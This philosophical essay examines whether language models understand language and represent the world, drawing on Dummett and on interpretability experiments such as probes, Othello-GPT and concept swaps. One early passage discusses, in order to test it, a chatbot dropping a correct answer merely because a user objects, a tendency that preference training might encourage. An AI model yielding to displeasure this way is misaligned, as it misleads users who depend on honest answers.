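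The gap therefore depends a good deal on the model and the task, and it can be partly closed. The researchers tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and putting worked examples in the prompt, neither of which changes the model's parameters. If a few examples bring out a skill, that suggests the model already had it but failed to use it, like a student who needed a hint. But detailed enough examples could also teach the skill on the spot.

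### Withdrawing a claim for the right reason

When a chatbot writes "The capital of France is Paris", a reader may infer that Paris is in France and reject the claim that Lyon is the capital. If someone corrects the chatbot, it adjusts its answer. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton concludes from such cases that language models take part in linguistic practice and are responsive to its norms. Leighton denies that they *own* these norms, as responsible speakers do by treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account.

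Leighton does not test how models respond to correction. The reason they adjust matters, because a chatbot that gave up "Paris" whenever a user objected would be responding to displeasure, not to a problem with its grounds for the answer. Training on people's preferences could even encourage this, if raters like being agreed with. One could test for the difference by pairing good objections with empty ones. For example, a tester could show the chatbot a government notice that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, and in another conversation merely say that they don't believe Warsaw is the capital. A speaker who understands what supports the claim that Warsaw is the capital should withdraw it in the first conversation and stand by it in the second. After seeing the notice, the speaker should also reconsider anything that depended on the claim, such as advice about where to look for an embassy.

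Even a model that passed might not be answerable in the way people are. If a friend gives you bad directions on Monday, you can take it up with her on Friday. A chatbot that keeps no record of Monday's conversation can apologise on Friday, but it has only your word that it made the mistake.

### What a chatbot shows by saying "either he did or he didn't"

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Either Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock or he did not, though nobody will ever know which." A realist might take this to show that the chatbot grasps a truth beyond evidence. The obvious reply is that people write such sentences and the model has learned to write as they do. If all its training text had come from intuitionists, it would presumably not have asserted the sentence.

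The model need not be repeating a particular sentence. If we asked it whether the number of olives in a jar that sank off Piraeus was odd or even, it might answer that it was one or the other, agree that nobody can find out, and refuse to say which is more likely. It might also object if we asked whether it is five o'clock on the sun. It would then be following a general pattern without applying it where it no longer makes sense.

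Dummett never discussed a chatbot that says "either it did or it didn't," but his reply to realists applies to it. He said that training in a formal practice does not guarantee an understanding of what the practice is about, and that a practice can be general and still have sensible exceptions. The reply applies equally to people. Most of us learned to say the sentence from others long before we considered whether a statement could be true even if we could never find evidence for it, and children raised by intuitionists might hesitate to say it. If the chatbot says it only out of habit, the realist needs something other than the sentence to show that a person says it out of more than habit.

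The person still differs from a text-only model because she has heard people sneeze and could have listened for a sneeze if she had been outside the cell that night. The model can describe such a listener but could not have been one, though a system with a microphone perhaps could. This difference concerns the word "sneezed", and it would be the same if the sentence were about somebody asleep in the next room.

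### Whether internal states could count

Researchers can also look inside a model for evidence of what it grasps, but Dummett's reason for setting brains aside applies to activations too. He held that meaning has to be open to everyone who speaks the language. Someone chatting with a model about bats sees the words but not the vectors, and the companies that run many of the best-known chatbots do not publish their parameters. Even researchers who can see the activations can label a pattern "bat" only because they already know which sentences are about bats.

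Interventions are a partial exception, because if researchers change an internal state and the model then writes something different, the new text is behaviour that anyone can read. Such experiments could help with potemkins by showing whether a model relies on the same state to define a haiku and to judge one. On Dummett's view, the finding would help explain the model's ability, but the model's understanding would still consist in what it can do with the word.

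What counts as public could also change. Suppose chatbots displayed a reliable reading of some internal state beside each answer, and people learned to respond to it as they respond to hesitation in a friend's voice. The reading would then be part of the conversation, and Dummett's argument would give no reason to exclude it. Someone who rejects the demand for publicity can already treat activations as direct evidence of what a model grasps, but she then needs another theory of content to determine what the activations are about.

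## What experiments on internal states show

Edinburgh is slightly further west than Bristol. Many people would guess the opposite, because they think of Edinburgh as a city on the east coast and of Bristol as part of the West Country. Suppose a language model gets this wrong too. Researchers could look for three grades of evidence that its internal states represent where the cities are:

- *Decoding.* They can work out a city's longitude from the activations that the model computes on reading its name. The activations then carry information about longitude, but the model may make no use of it.
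- *Intervention.* They change the activations so that the longitude they decode for Edinburgh moves, and the model's answers about Edinburgh change to match. This shows that the model uses the information.
- *Error.* The activations put Edinburgh east of Bristol, the model answers "east" for that reason, and it answers "west" once researchers correct the activations. The state then has a job in the model and has done it badly, so there is a sense in which it is mistaken.

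These grades roughly match Harding's criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. Even the best grade leaves open the possibility that a network's internal states are about words rather than the world. People write "Edinburgh" near "east coast" and "Bristol" near "West Country" because of where the cities are, so a network that had learned only which words appear together would have internal states that roughly match the map. This text-statistics explanation fits a surprising number of the results.

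### How a probe works

To decode longitude, researchers run thousands of place names through the model and record the activations for each one as a list of numbers $a$. They then fit a probe. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If $y$ is a place's true longitude and $w$ is the list of weights, the fitting program looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum (y - a \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

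where the sum runs over the places. The first term is the probe's error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents in the data. Researchers then test the probe on places they left out of the fitting. They usually report $R^2$, which is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the probe does no better than guessing the average longitude each time.

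A flexible enough probe might compute the property on its own, as a person can work out a chess position from a list of moves. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple, or by fitting the same kind of probe to a network with random parameters or to data with shuffled answers. If the probe does equally well in these tests, its success does not depend on anything the model learned.

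### Colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) studied three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The researchers took the 18 colour words that 51 people had used most when naming 330 colour chips. Each word has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. Each model produced a vector for each word from sentences such as "the skirt is red".

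The researchers ranked the pairs of words twice, by how similar their vectors were and by how similar the colours look, and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance. They also fitted a linear probe from vectors to colours and subtracted the score it got when they shuffled the colours. For comparison, they did the same with vectors from two much simpler sources, a count of which words occur within three places of each colour word and fastText, which, like Word2Vec, gives each word a single fixed vector.

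| Source of the vectors | Agreement of rankings | Probe score above shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT (best layer) | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA (best layer) | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The match with perceived colour is modest but unlikely to be chance, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. So some of the structure of colour can be learned from text. But simple word counts already contain most of what the probe finds in BERT. Abdou and colleagues say that the language models do markedly better than word counts, and their best figure for the rankings, 0.33, does come from RoBERTa. But that figure is for colour words given without a sentence, and in that setting BERT and ELECTRA averaged close to zero across their layers.

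They also found that colour words matched the colour space less well if they tended to occur with particular neighbours. This suggests that writing habits help shape the vectors, since how often people write "white wine" has nothing to do with how white looks.

### Places and dates

The best-known decoding study is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fed Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places around the world and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. For the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.911. The probes did nearly as well for the years in which historical figures died (0.835) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.885), but badly for places within New York City (0.359), most of which are obscure. More flexible probes were hardly better than linear ones.

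They were careful about what the probe might be adding. Suppose the model has no map at all, only a separate marker for each country. A probe could then get a fair latitude for any place by adding up the markers, each multiplied by its own country's average latitude:

$$\text{latitude} \approx \sum_{c} (\text{average latitude of } c) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the place is in } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

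If the model only marked which country each place was in, a probe could still predict locations by learning the countries' positions from the researchers' map data. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions lay closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so guessing would give 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but in the wrong position. This is worse than a real map should do but much better than country markers alone would allow. The researchers call the result weak evidence and note that the model might have markers for regions that don't follow national borders. They suggest examining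 copies of the model saved during training to see whether markers for particular places appear first and later settle into a shared geometry.

The researchers also intervened on a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model that was active in proportion to how recent a work was. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. For all three works, this could change the decade that the model wrote next. This suggests that the model uses the neuron, which decoding information from its activity would not show. But three works are a small sample, and the experiment tested dates, not places.

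### Maps from word counts

In 2012, the psychologists Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh argued that the wording of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. If so, we could use the text alone to recover a fairly accurate map of a place that does not exist, because Tolkien wrote as if its locations had definite positions. Finding a map in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model has been in contact with any real place.

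*World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies this thought to decoding studies like Gurnee and Tegmark's. It examines fixed word vectors, which come from a much simpler system than a transformer, and looks for words whose similarity to a place's name correlates with the place's position. Places whose names are more similar to "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue" tend to be further south. Similarity to a single word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of these words states a coordinate. A probe that combines many such words can locate a place reasonably well, though nobody would say that the word "dengue" represents latitude.

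A mathematical result explains why the shapes are so regular. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often the names of two times or places occur together depends mainly on how far apart the times or places are. The names of the months show what follows from this. Number them from 1 to 12, and suppose that months $i$ and $j$ occur together with a frequency $g(i-j)$ that depends only on how many months separate them, with December next to January. Then for every month $i$,

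$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} g(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \kappa \cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},$$

where $\kappa$ is the same number throughout, and the equation also holds with sines. In other words, a single wave through the year is a basic pattern in the table of frequencies. Methods for making word vectors in effect keep the strongest such patterns and discard the rest. If $g$ falls off smoothly as months get further apart, the single wave is the strongest pattern that distinguishes one month from another, and month $i$ ends up near the point

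$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right).$$

These twelve points lie on a circle, in order. By similar reasoning, historical years form a curve and places form a curved sheet, like a bent map. The researchers proved their results only for word vectors, but found that the predictions also hold for various larger models.

This derivation is the strongest form of the text-statistics explanation because it predicts the findings in advance. But it doesn't show that the resulting states are about words. Neighboring months occur together in text because they are close in the year. Someone who thinks a model's states are about the world can accept the whole derivation as an account of how the model acquired the information. The derivation does show that decoding can't settle whether the states are about words or the world, since both sides expect the same map.

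### Othello

Interventions are easier to interpret in a small artificial world. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so working out the board position from the list of moves takes some work.

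The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of tokens, one for each square played, and the network learned only to predict the next token. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorization does not explain this, because a second copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

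A network can predict well without keeping track of the whole board, because naming one legal move often requires knowing only part of the position, and two different positions can allow the same moves. So the researchers used probes to read from the network's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for a network with random parameters. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network.

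They then changed the network's activations. To fit a probe, one adjusts the probe and leaves the activations alone. For the intervention, they left the probe alone and adjusted the activations $x$, in small steps of the form

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the board that the researchers want and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In this way they could make a white disc read as black. It was not enough to do this in one layer, because the next layer tended to restore the original colour, so they repeated the change in each later layer.

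If the network uses this state, its predictions should now fit the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the researchers compared its top predictions with the full set of legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, the network made 0.12 mistakes per case on average. Its predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68 mistakes on the same boards. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game contained such a board, so the network cannot have learned a statistic about what follows one, and it seems to apply something like the rules of Othello to something like a board.

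In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why linear probes had failed. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so a disc's label switches every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked, and Millière and Buckner report that a simple linear change to the activations was then enough to alter the predicted moves. The earlier probes had failed because researchers had fitted them to their own categories instead of the network's. That mistake is much easier to make with a model of ordinary language, where nobody can list the possible categories.

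Othello-GPT is the best evidence that a network trained only to predict tokens can build a working model of the situation underlying them. It is much less helpful on whether such a state is about the world or about text. Every list of moves determines exactly one position, so the text can never misdescribe the board. Most of these boards also never existed, because a computer generated the games. No experiment with Othello would distinguish a state that represents an abstract position in the game from one that represents a useful summary of the tokens so far. The difference matters for a city like Edinburgh, because people can write false things about it.

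### Capital cities

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, ran the experiment on capitals that Williams cites as a sign that processing may respond to relations between vectors. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. Its intermediate state favours "Poland" until one layer adds the vector that leads to "Warsaw". So that nothing else would prompt the model to name a capital, they tested this vector on a nonsense string that repeated "table mug free China", at a point where the model was about to write "China" again. They substituted the vector for what several late layers would have added, and it still led to "Beijing".

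Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the right capital on average from about tenth place to third among the model's predictions, and the capital reached first place 21.3 per cent of the time. Occasionally the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues think it failed in as many as 37 per cent of cases because the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, for example when its training text rarely mentioned them. People also know less about places they seldom read about, and their beliefs are still about those places. So these weak associations don't by themselves show that the model's states are only about text statistics, even though how often a text mentions a country has no bearing on which city is its capital.

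A more serious problem is that the method worked best on a task that has nothing to do with the world. A vector that capitalised words put the right answer first 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.8 per cent for one that turned verbs into the past tense. So the model gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" in much the same way as it gets from a lower-case word to a capitalised one, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes a relation between a country and a city from a relation between two strings. Similar arithmetic also works in much simpler systems. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which describes early word vectors, reports that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" leads to "Rome".

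### Swapping a spider for an ant

The results of more recent interventions on much larger models are harder to explain as links between pairs of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes experiments on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Its title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace in the brain. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

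The method starts by measuring how a small change to an internal state affects what the model goes on to write. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's state at the same position or a later one, the researchers compute the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

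over a thousand varied texts. From this they get one vector per token, the direction in that layer that most increases the model's general tendency to write the token, now or later. The researchers can measure how much of the "spider" vector is in a state. They can also exchange it for the same amount of the "ant" vector and leave the rest of the state as it was.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the researchers found "spider" in its middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such replacements produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on the smallest model and 70 per cent on two larger ones.

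The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" vector simply contains some "8". Swaps of the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to get the number. They also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. This fits a representation of a country better than a link between two words. However, the swaps often failed. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

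These experiments also show that most of what a probe detects may have little effect on the model's answer. The researchers fitted a probe for the unspoken step in 90 questions and split it into two parts. The part made up of the word-linked vectors accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from acting through the word-linked part.

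In one experiment, the model had read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. There may be no single answer to which language the model represented the passage as being in, because different tasks draw on different states.

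Text statistics can still explain all this, though the explanation has to be more elaborate. By definition, the "spider" vector is the one that makes the model more likely to write the word "spider". People also write that ants have six legs, so a model that had learned how statements combine could get from "ant" to "six" without any state that was about insects. But if a state stands for the same thing across many questions, leads to the consequences that follow for that thing, and can be swapped for another with the right results, then calling it a state "about the word" means only that the model acquired it from text. Theories of content differ on how much that matters.

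### Whether different models converge

Huh and colleagues propose that large models are converging on the structure of reality. To test this, researchers give two models the same items, such as photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each model, they calculate how similar its states are for every pair of items, then compare the results. The similarities agree if, for example, both models have similar states for a dog and a wolf but a very different state for a teapot. Landau and Keren point out that the hypothesis can also be read as the weaker claim that the models share a statistical model of whatever produced their data, which implies nothing about reality itself.

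Newer studies have found more agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision-only and language-only models share structure that reflects subtle distinctions in human judgments. It also cites a 2024 finding that vectors from language models sometimes predict activity in the brain's higher visual areas better than vision models do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the spider experiment's method to compare models. It finds that the word-linked vectors of language models and vision models mostly match after a single rotation, which preserves all distances. The researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both pictures and text. The second model's output then placed the object named by the word in that region and nowhere else in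 the image.

The experiment is striking because a vector from a system that has never processed an image can stand in for something seen. But the vector by definition promotes a word, so part of the effect may be that the second model becomes more likely to output that word. The restriction to one region is better evidence, since a general tendency to output "dog" would not depend on where in the picture the researchers put the vector.

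Other results show low agreement between language and vision models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a language model with 72 billion parameters scores only 0.154 on the original benchmark, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the vision models. A network several hundred times smaller, trained only on the texts that accompany web images, scores 0.184. CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on pictures and captions together, scores 0.124. In this comparison, the kind of text a network was trained on mattered more than whether it was trained with pictures. The same paper proves that two networks must learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict one world and their training links the same states of that world, but ordinary language models do not meet these ideal conditions.

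*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a doubt about the measurements. It compared language models of between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.612, but the same measure gave 0.864 for untrained networks with random parameters. Much of the similarity among language models may therefore come from their shared design. The similarity was also highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so it did not show that they had got something right. This is less of a problem for comparisons between vision and language, where the inputs differ, but those comparisons need a similar check, such as Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance matches.

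Even perfect convergence would not determine what the states are about, because the permutation argument applies to a shared geometry as much as to a single one. Convergence also does not count against the text-statistics explanation. If the statistics of text mirror the world, a network that has learned only those statistics should come to resemble one that has learned from photographs. Convergence does help to rule out a cruder version of that explanation, in which language models pick up quirks of wording unconnected to what the words describe.

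### Errors that a model makes by itself

In all the interventions above, the researchers caused the errors. They made a state wrong and the model gave a wrong answer, which shows that the state is *able* to mislead the model. It would be better evidence of misrepresentation if a state were wrong before anyone touched it. To show this for Edinburgh, researchers would have to do three things:

1. Collect pairs of cities that the model puts in the wrong order, and pairs that it gets right.
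2. Decode the longitudes, and check that they are in the wrong order mainly for the pairs that the model gets wrong.
3. Move the states to the true longitudes, and check that this corrects the wrong answers and leaves the right ones alone.

The second step matters because a model can have an accurate state and still answer badly, for example if it misreads the question. Othello would be an easy place to start. Li and his colleagues trained another version of their network on about 112,000 games from human competitions, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. Their best probe for this network misread 9.4 per cent of squares. If the misread squares were mostly the ones that made the predicted move illegal, the network would have been applying the rules correctly to a mistaken representation of the board. We can't tell whether this happened from the two percentages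 alone.

### Where text and fact disagree

Finding such errors would still not show whether a state was supposed to match the facts or what people write. As Williams recognises, we need cases where the two differ to find out which.

An estimate of longitude based only on the words that occur near a city's name would probably put Edinburgh too far east, because of "east coast", and Bristol too far west, because of "West Country". Researchers could use simple word vectors to make such estimates for thousands of places and compare them with an atlas. They could then fit a probe to the language model's states using only places where the estimate and the atlas agree, so that the probe favours neither, and apply it to places where they disagree. If the probe puts Edinburgh where the word vectors do, that would support the text-statistics explanation. If it puts Edinburgh where the atlas does, the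 model has at least learned more than which words occur together.

The researchers should then intervene as Williams proposed. They could move the states for the disputed cities towards the atlas locations, then towards the word-based estimates, and see which makes the model better at its task. Since the task depends on the model's training, as in the example of Warsaw and Kraków, they should compare the same model before and after feedback training. This would also show whether feedback changes which structure the states follow. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept either result, because their theory allows feedback to change what a state is about without changing the state itself. But it would be easier to believe that feedback had turned states about words into states about cities if it also moved them towards the atlas locations.

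Existing studies have carried out parts of this design. Abdou and colleagues compared word counts with language models on the same colours, and *World Properties without World Models* compares fixed word vectors with transformers on the same places. But a higher overall score for the language model is not enough, because it could come entirely from items on which text and fact agree. Gurnee and Tegmark report how close their probes came to the true coordinates on average, which doesn't show how close they came for places where the writing is misleading.

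A clear result in favour of the atlas would also need careful interpretation. The training text contains tables of coordinates and sentences stating that Edinburgh is west of Bristol. A model that relied on these would have learned the truth from text, as most people who know it did. In the work on symmetry, the geometry of word vectors also hardly changed when some of the frequencies behind it were disturbed, so a map based on thousands of places might put Edinburgh correctly even if the words around its own name were misleading. The experiment can therefore test a specific claim about which statistics a model relies on, such as how often two names occur together, but not the undisputed claim that a text-only model relies on some kind of text.
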